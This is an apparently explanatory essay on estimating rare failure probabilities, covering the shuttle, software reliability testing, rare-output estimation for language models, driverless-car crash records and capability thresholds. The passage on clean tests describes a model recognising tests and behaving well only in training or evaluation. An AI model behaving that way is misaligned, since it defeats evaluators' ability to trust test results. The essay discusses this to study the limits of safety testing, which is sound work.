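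Flight records supported the higher estimates. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care over parts and inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost the shuttle on two of them, or about 1 in 68.

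The managers also misused the safety factor. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas had eroded them on some earlier flights, once to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it has not fallen, because its designers never meant the beam to crack. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out three times as much on the next one.

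The same thing had happened more gradually with the turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. The original rule let an engine fly for only half as long as two test engines had run without failure, a safety factor of 2. Inspectors then found cracked blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit, which left no margin. Some later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. One proposal would have counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but doubted that anyone knew this well enough.

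The managers' failure probability had little connection with the flight record, and they calculated their safety factor from a failure point they had changed. Feynman himself relied on failure counts throughout, and he praised the shuttle's software checks, in which a separate team tried to break each program and treated any error it found as very serious. He did not conclude that NASA should give up either failure probabilities or safety factors.

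### Ranking weaknesses when the total is unreliable

George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer who advised the NRC on reactor safety, thinks critics of risk analysis focus too much on the total probability of failure. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003), he argues that analysts do this work to find out how a system can fail and which failures matter most, and that experienced analysts become more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower. He cites an early risk assessment that put the chance of losing the shuttle at between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76 per flight, which is far closer to its actual record than 1 in 100,000. He also says NASA did very little, if anything, with such numbers.

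His best example is a study of the power units that drove the shuttle's hydraulics. Engineers using a traditional method had listed 313 ways the units could fail and marked 106 as critical. The risk assessment showed that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the shuttle or its crew through these units, and two of the 20 were missing from the critical list. NASA could therefore work on 20 problems instead of 106. At an incinerator for chemical weapons in Tooele, Utah, analysts found that the greatest danger to workers was vapour building up and igniting in an airlock. The plant was still under construction, so the builders added a vent.

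These results do not depend on an accurate total. If every probability in a study is ten times too low, the ranking stays the same. But errors are rarely so uniform, and common causes in particular can change the order. Suppose an analyst compares the failure of both of a plant's pumps with another route to disaster that has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the analyst treats the pumps as independent, losing both will seem ten times less likely than the other route. If 5% of their failures have a common cause, it is actually five times more likely. A ranking also leaves out anything the analysts never considered.

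Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, and co-authors object that defences like this one depend on telling good risk assessments from bad ones, which is very difficult. Apostolakis relies on independent experts to do that, and would not use any result in a decision until they have reviewed it. The review of WASH-1400 supports both sides. Outside reviewers found its flaws, but only after publication, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the calculations were almost impossible to follow.

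Some critics see no point in calculating failure probabilities when the uncertainty is so large. Apostolakis replies that the uncertainty exists with or without the calculation, and that officials have to decide anyway. This is persuasive when they are deciding what to repair first, but less so when they are deciding whether to operate the plant at all, because that depends on the plant's total risk. The NRC handles such decisions by keeping its margins and defence in depth, and Apostolakis agrees that risk numbers should never settle a safety decision alone.

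Apostolakis also lists what the analyses handle badly or not at all: operators who make an accident worse, a poor safety culture, mistakes in design and manufacture, and software. He credits analysts for not using the many published formulas that assign a failure rate to a program without looking inside it, because he considers their assumptions dubious. Engineers still rely on traditional protections for software, he says, such as testing extensively and using several different programs.

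## How much testing a small failure probability requires

Fault trees require a failure probability for every part, but engineers rarely have a trustworthy one for software. They can estimate it by running the program many times and counting the failures. This works well for a program that fails on 1 run in 100. If the program never fails in testing, they can only estimate an upper limit on its failure probability, using a simple rule.

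### The rule of three

Call the unknown failure probability per use p. If the uses are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run this long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

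p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/n. If the true probability were higher than that, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. A single failure in the n tests raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

Drug regulators require this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of 1,500 patients suffers liver failure, the drug could still cause it in up to 1 patient in 500, though the real risk may be far lower or even zero. The article notes that the rule can therefore make some side effects look more common than they are.

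If an AI developer tests a model on 10,000 requests and it handles every one safely, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that bound allows up to 300 failures a day. To lower it to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 million tests without a failure. To lower it to one failure in about three years, the developer would need 3 billion. The same calculation applies to driverless cars, with miles driven in place of requests.

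### Why testing cannot confirm one failure in a billion hours

Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to software that people's lives depend on. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software's faults are there from the start rather than developing through wear. Software appears to fail at random only because inputs from the outside world arrive in an unpredictable order.

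The two NASA researchers considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter per hour than aviation's limit. One copy of such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait for the first failure to about 114 years, but one failure would still be too few for a confident estimate.

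Programmers usually fix faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also tried extrapolating from how much a program improved with each fix. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

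Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can try ten a second, the test takes only 1.3 years. This matters for AI because a company can run many copies of a language model at once and doesn't have to wait for users to type. But Butler and Finelli also observe that somebody has to decide whether each answer was right, which can take much longer than producing it.

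Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a clean run. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failure in t₀ hours, the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. To conclude that it has an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, the tester must first see it do so for a billion hours. A tester who starts out confident needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that initial confidence. After only 1,000 hours of testing, a tester can conclude that the program has an even chance of running a million hours without failure only if they believed something close to that before testing began.

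A company's track record only partly justifies such confidence. If its methods have succeeded on all of n similar projects, the same kind of calculation gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that they will succeed on the next. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. The calculation also assumes that the projects are similar, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar two software projects are.

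Littlewood and Strigini also don't think a safety margin easily fills the gap. A bridge builder can design for, say, 1.5 times the most load the bridge will ever carry. Software fails on particular combinations of events, and there is usually no single stress, like load, to which engineers could apply a margin. The same objection applies to AI models unless developers can find a quantity that rises as a model gets closer to misbehaving.

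Engineers can instead design the surrounding plant or vehicle so that it doesn't need near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to have other safety mechanisms.

### Redundant versions and shared mistakes

Engineers hoped to reach very low failure rates by combining several mediocre programs. Separate teams write three versions from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about

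3 × (0.000001)² = 3 in a trillion

At one run per second, that is about 1 in 100 million per hour, and testers can check a rate of 1 in a million for each version. But like the calculation for the two reactor pumps, this one assumes that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli show that without that assumption, the hourly failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

In the best-known test of independence, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini argue that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail, even when the teams never communicate. They accept that extra versions improve reliability, though by much less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities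 would suggest.

Testing cannot establish whether two versions of a very reliable system fail independently. If they fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers may wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently. A company that uses one AI model to check another has the same problem, especially if the two learned from similar data.

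### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few experts could honestly write down a complete set of prior beliefs about a program's failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early formal treatment of claims based on partial beliefs. In this approach, which engineers now call conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states a partial belief, and the analyst considers every complete set of beliefs that fits it and takes the most pessimistic result.

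For example, an expert is 99% sure that a program fails on no more than 1 use in 10,000. In the worst case, the remaining 1% of belief is that the program always fails. The probability that it fails on its next use is then

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The expert's small doubt adds about a hundred times as much to this figure as the failure rate the expert thinks likely. Testing quickly removes most of that doubt, since a program that always fails would fail the first test. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case probability that the next use fails is just over 1 in 10,000. The rule of three, which uses no prior belief, gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 from the same tests.

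The improvement comes from the expert's 99%, so the expert has to defend that number. An engineer might be able to do so for a small program that resembles many earlier ones, but it is hard to see who could for a new frontier model. The method may be most useful for showing how much of a claim rests on testing and how much on opinion. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends the method to the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

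### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a request gets a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. Developers can use it to measure how close each request comes to causing a failure, even if no test has produced one, which testers of ordinary software usually cannot do.

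The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They then plot each of the ten highest scores in the test set against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. The points often lie close to a straight line, as extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, predicts for many kinds of data. The researchers make the forecast by extending the line from the riskiest request in 1,000 to the riskiest in 100,000.

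To test the forecasts, the researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The straight-line forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, though 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted one curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

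Most of these experiments measured the model's chance of producing one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key term from the instructions, and the typical error was a factor of only about 1.5. No forecast covered more than a thousand times as many requests as the test set, and the test requests always came from the same source as the later ones.

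*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on real user prompts that a dataset labels as toxic. It forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. One cause of such errors is a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a million test prompts will probably include none of that kind, and the line will describe only the more ordinary prompts. But 10 billion uses will include about a hundred of the rare prompts.

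Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that the riskiest cases in a large set of inputs fall close to the line predicted from a small set. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk. Littlewood and Strigini had similarly urged engineers to design systems so that others could check them. So far, the evidence for this training method comes from simple games and models of modest size.

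### Estimating rare outputs directly

Another approach, called importance sampling, makes failures more common during the test and then corrects for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They sample answers from this unsafe version and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 1 time in 10 and the original gives it 1 time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

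The researchers first showed why testing only one answer per request is misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave only their single most likely answer, each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. Importance sampling matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. A developer interested in one failure in a billion needs a far larger reduction.

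Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much smaller probabilities in much simpler models, with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random strings of text and estimated how often a particular word or word fragment would come next, allowing each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. The true probabilities, which they knew from about 4 billion runs, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

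One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that produced the rare output. The other fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extended it into the tail. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But some methods often gave estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all the results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

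Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer would not have those true probabilities. When they compared the unadjusted estimates, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest outputs, while the best of the older tail-fitting methods tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps, much as nine successive 1-in-10 chances make one in a billion. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from one output to another. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older method that overestimated often scored better. A deliberately high estimate includes a safety margin, and whether a company wants one depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

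Other work from 2026 studies more realistic outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics and computational chemistry. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift their effort towards half-written answers that seem likely to turn harmful, so they don't need to build an unsafe version of the model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, concentrate on inputs likely to cause mistakes and find that models with indistinguishable benchmark scores can have substantially different failure rates. These methods reduce the amount of sampling needed, but the developer still has to choose which inputs and which failures to study.

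### When clean tests count for less

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. If a developer's 10,000 tests consist of 100 requests, each in 100 wordings, and the model treats all wordings of a request alike, the developer has only 100 independent tests. The upper bound is then 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000. But Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The developer therefore has somewhere between 100 and 10,000 independent tests but doesn't know how many.

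Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlations between tests can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that, under the most cautious assumptions, passing more tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a program. This can happen because a slightly substandard program would also produce a very long run without failures if passing one test made it almost certain to pass the next.

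Tests must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one setting to the other. With language models, some users look for requests that make the model fail. A request that would turn up by chance once in 100 million uses can become common once someone finds and shares it, so even a representative test can go out of date after release.

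The rule fails more completely if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model recognises 9,000 of the 10,000 tests and is always careful in those. Only the other 1,000 show how it behaves in real use, so the bound rises to 3 in 1,000, or up to 3,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. If it recognises all 10,000, the tests give no bound, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

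Language models sometimes write that they seem to be in a test. A tester could not work out how far to correct the bound by counting those remarks, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Wu and Hilton discuss the extreme case, a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or in real use and behaves well only in training. They suggest defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to any input the model might receive after release, then estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour across that distribution. Catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model could not cause one by accident. A search for inputs that cause failure could still miss a clue as hard to guess as a password. This is partly why Wu and Hilton remain interested in estimates based on a model's internal activity, which do not require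 finding such an input, even though these methods were less accurate in their experiments.

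## Safe-distance rules and crash rates for driverless cars

Engineers have argued over margins and failure probabilities more directly for driverless cars than for almost any other AI in public use. Some wanted to judge the cars by their crash record. Others thought nobody could test a car for long enough to do this, and proposed that it always keep a calculated minimum distance from other traffic. Testing would take so long because road deaths are rare per mile driven. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

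### How many miles would prove a car safe

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. It began with the easiest case, in which the cars never kill anyone. The rule of three then gives the distance needed for 95% confidence as 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's fleet of 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

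Real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also considered cars that are 20% safer than human drivers. If H is the human death rate and λ is the cars' lower rate, the number of miles needed is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))² ≈ 11 billion miles

The two numbers on top come from the bell curve and correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. The same 100 cars would need 518 years. If they were only 5% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

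More common events require much less driving. To show a 20% improvement, the cars would need to drive 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

The death rate from human driving also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At a rate of 1.4, the required test distance falls from 275 million miles to 214 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not simply "drive their way to safety", and recommended other testing methods, pilot schemes, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

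A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, who also helped write a later reanalysis, objected that this method ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would develop a driverless car without taking many precautions, which give some confidence in it before it reaches the road. The contributor accepted, however, that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a safe record depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

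### A minimum distance instead of a crash rate

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, wanted to stop using miles driven as proof of safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, called that approach "naive at best". They thought the public would accept no more than one death per billion hours of driving, a rate they took to be a thousand times lower than that of human drivers. A billion hours is about 30 billion miles, and 95% confidence would take three times as many. Any change to the software that plans the car's movements would mean repeating those miles. They did not think simulation solved this, because a simulator that is accurate for one version of the software may not show how people react to an odd manoeuvre by the next version.

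Their alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, since a car with traffic on every side cannot escape a neighbour that swerves into it. RSS aims to guarantee that the car never causes one. It turns five rules of careful driving into mathematics, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "do not cut in recklessly". The rule for following another car on the same road is

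d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

- d is the smallest safe gap between the two cars (zero if the formula gives a negative number)
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that delay
- b is the least it will brake afterwards
- B is the hardest the front car might brake

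The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops.

Suppose both cars are on a motorway at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour. The rear car responds in half a second and might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in the meantime. It then brakes at 4, while the front car might brake at 8:

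d = 15 + 0.25 + 31²/8 − 30²/16 ≈ 79 metres

That is 2.6 seconds of driving, compared with the two seconds in a common rule of thumb.

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking within time ρ, at a rate of at least b, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which starts at a safe distance and always follows this rule will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs, to confirm that no collisions occur.

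*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identifies a case that Mobileye's original proof left out by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but a rear car with much better brakes could hit the front car while both are still slowing down, even though the formula has it stopping safely behind. The paper extends the formula to cover this case.

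### The assumptions behind the distance

The proof is only as reliable as the values in the formula. In the motorway example, if the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap rises from 79 to 90 metres. If the rear car left only 79 metres and braked no harder than the assumed 4, it would hit the stopped car at about 34 kilometres per hour. But if both cars brake at 8, 19 metres is enough.

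A driverless car cannot know these values exactly. Koopman and colleagues point out that the driver in front may have fitted better brakes or tyres, and that the car's own brakes may be worn, wet or overheated. On a snowy road, the front car's tyres may be on cleared tarmac while the rear car's are on ice. At 25 metres per second, the safe distances the researchers calculate range from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car can brake. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded their work.

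Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher value for B, the assumed maximum braking of the car in front, protects against more cars but makes the driving more timid. An infinite value would mean treating every car ahead as stationary. They want regulators to set reasonable values that differ for wet or icy roads. This would make clear who is responsible for a crash, but a car in front could still brake harder than the regulated value.

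Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as flat dry road or a hill with patches of ice. Engineers would prove that a certain distance is safe in the worst case for each category, and the car would estimate which category it was in. They prefer this to putting probabilities into the formula, because that could undo much of the benefit of a proof. The car's safety would still depend on the probability that it chose the right category.

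Perception errors are a second weakness, since a car that doesn't detect a stopped lorry will keep no distance from it. Here Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues return to a reliability target: no more than one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours. Three sensing systems, built separately and using different technologies, vote on whether a situation is dangerous. A system can miss a real danger or report one that isn't there. If each system makes either mistake with a probability of at most p, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most

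6 × c × p²

where c is how many times more often two systems fail together than they would if they were independent. With p at 1 in 100,000 per hour and c at 1, the result is 6 in 10 billion, which meets the target. The company could then test each system for roughly 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole for a billion. But if c is 1,000, the result is 600 times the target.

Mobileye argues that c is low because the sensors work in different ways. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar, while stray metal objects interfere with radar more than cameras. In fog, a camera tends to miss objects, while a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, tends to detect objects that aren't there. This gives more reason to expect independent errors from the sensors than from separately written programs, but testing still cannot confirm that c is low.

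Critics also worry that strict values would block traffic. Koopman and colleagues doubt that other drivers would tolerate a kilometre between cars on a warm summer day just because a road might sometimes be icy. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, answered that a car can brake early and gently only when its gap is unsafe, rather than driving slowly everywhere. They contrasted this with existing emergency brakes, which act on the time left before a collision at current speeds. By that measure, a car 3 centimetres behind another at 36 kilometres per hour counts as safe if their speeds are almost equal.

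They estimated that their system could prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. Existing warning and braking systems were associated with 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. The 99% estimate assumes that hardware, software and sensors fail in fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous situations. Gentle braking requires more distance, so it does more to prevent sudden stops than to save space on a crowded road.

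### Crash rates after 271 million miles

Driverless taxis have since travelled far enough to answer part of RAND's question. The largest record comes from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

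| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human rate. The interval for serious crashes is widest because Waymo had only three.

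The human rate is itself an estimate. Waymo calculates it from police reports of passenger-vehicle crashes, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

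Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. The front-to-rear totals do not separate crashes in which a Waymo hit the car in front from those in which another driver hit the Waymo, and no following-distance rule can prevent the second kind. These figures also do not test RSS, which is Mobileye's system.

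Other researchers have also compared driverless cars with human drivers. An insurance study of 25.3 million miles, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found that driverless cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often. Its results are consistent, however, with the reduction in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo's researchers found over 56.7 million miles.

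In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, published an independent study of about 50 million miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The institute's crash rate for Waymo is about twice the injury-crash rate that Waymo reports, so it probably includes many minor crashes. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Waymo crashes less often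 than human drivers in these studies, but the size of the difference depends on which crashes the researchers count.

### Software updates, new cities and deaths

Waymo's total combines miles driven over several years, while the company was changing its software. The reduction in serious crashes has stayed high, at 92% in Waymo's update after 170 million miles and 94% in Waymo (2026) after 220 million. But only about 50 million of those miles were driven in the latest three months. Human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes over that distance, so Waymo would probably notice if an update made its cars have serious crashes as often as human drivers. Human drivers would have caused only about half a death, so three months of driving is too little to detect a similar change in the death rate. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready for the road, and treats the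 crash record as later confirmation.

New cities raise the same difficulty. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, which it reports as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have about a one in seven chance of having none. Analysts also warn that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so their record is weak evidence of how they would do on a country road or in a city with heavy snow.

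Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would die in 271.3 million miles. If nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo, the 95% upper bound on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, very close to the human rate in RAND's calculation. One death would raise the bound to about 1.7. The national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, so even a record with no deaths would not show how Waymo compares with human drivers on city streets. RAND was therefore right to be pessimistic about comparing death rates, even though Waymo's cars have now driven almost 275 million miles.

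### Why injuries were easier to estimate

Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 350 times the national death rate in RAND's calculation, so injury crashes are common enough to count. Waymo's improvement was also far larger than the 20% in RAND's example, and larger differences take fewer miles to detect.

The cars record how far they drive, and American rules require their operators to report even minor collisions, so researchers can calculate a crash rate and compare it with the rate for human drivers from police records. Without the human rate, regulators would have had to decide for themselves whether Waymo's crash rate was low enough.

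Frequent minor crashes are not enough to estimate the rate of rare severe ones. In Waymo's human benchmark, about 1 injury crash in 18 is serious. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about 10 serious ones, but they included 3. The human ratio overestimated the number of serious crashes here, but it could underestimate it for another company's cars or for a kind of crash that human drivers rarely have.

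## Capability thresholds and the buffers set below them

Developers of frontier models have no record of catastrophes comparable to Waymo's record of crashes, so most of them rely on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a level of AI ability at which the developer should strengthen its protections or stop.

Threshold descriptions can be detailed. A model reaches CB-2, the higher weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if it can stand in for world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. The team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The baseline is what such a team could do using only the AI models of 2023.

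Capability thresholds and their buffers don't measure the probability of harm, which also depends on who can get access to the model and how well its safeguards work. If two models are equally capable, but one runs on guarded servers for fifty vetted laboratories and anyone can download the other, they are on the same side of the threshold but pose very different risks. Similarly, two steel bars with the same safety factor can have very different failure probabilities.

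A threshold is still useful for ruling out risk. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, it matters little how many people ask it to. Once a model has crossed the threshold, how dangerous it is depends on the other factors, which a developer has to estimate separately to know the expected harm.

Some thresholds also depend on how people use the model. Anthropic's threshold for misalignment applies to systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and to deceive. A company could therefore cause a model to meet this threshold by giving it more access, without changing the model.

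A training-compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under European Union law, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can work out this number before training begins, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone tests the model. But compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, because better training methods produce more ability from the same compute, and better tools can make a finished model more capable with no further training. It is still a reasonable way to decide which models need testing.

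### How elicitation shrinks a margin

Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 50% on some test, and its newest model scores 30%. The safety margin appears to be 20 points. Then someone finds that better prompts and tools would raise the model's scores by half:

30% × 1.5 = 45%

Only 5 points of the margin remain, and the safety factor has fallen from about 1.7 to 1.1. A two-thirds improvement would have removed the margin.

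The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a skilled user could draw out. Developers can't measure it directly, because it depends on techniques they haven't tried. The 50% threshold is uncertain too, and if the model becomes dangerous at 45% instead, better elicitation uses up the whole margin.

Tests can leave out even known techniques. Anthropic (2026) admits in its published history of the policy that some of its early evaluations omitted two basic ones: having the model write out its reasoning before answering, and having it answer several times and keeping the best answer. The company thought there was little risk that it had badly underestimated its models.

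Anthropic's original policy set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a requirement to match the effort it expected from real adversaries. The newer rule is more relevant to the risk but would be much harder for an outsider to check.

### The sixfold buffer

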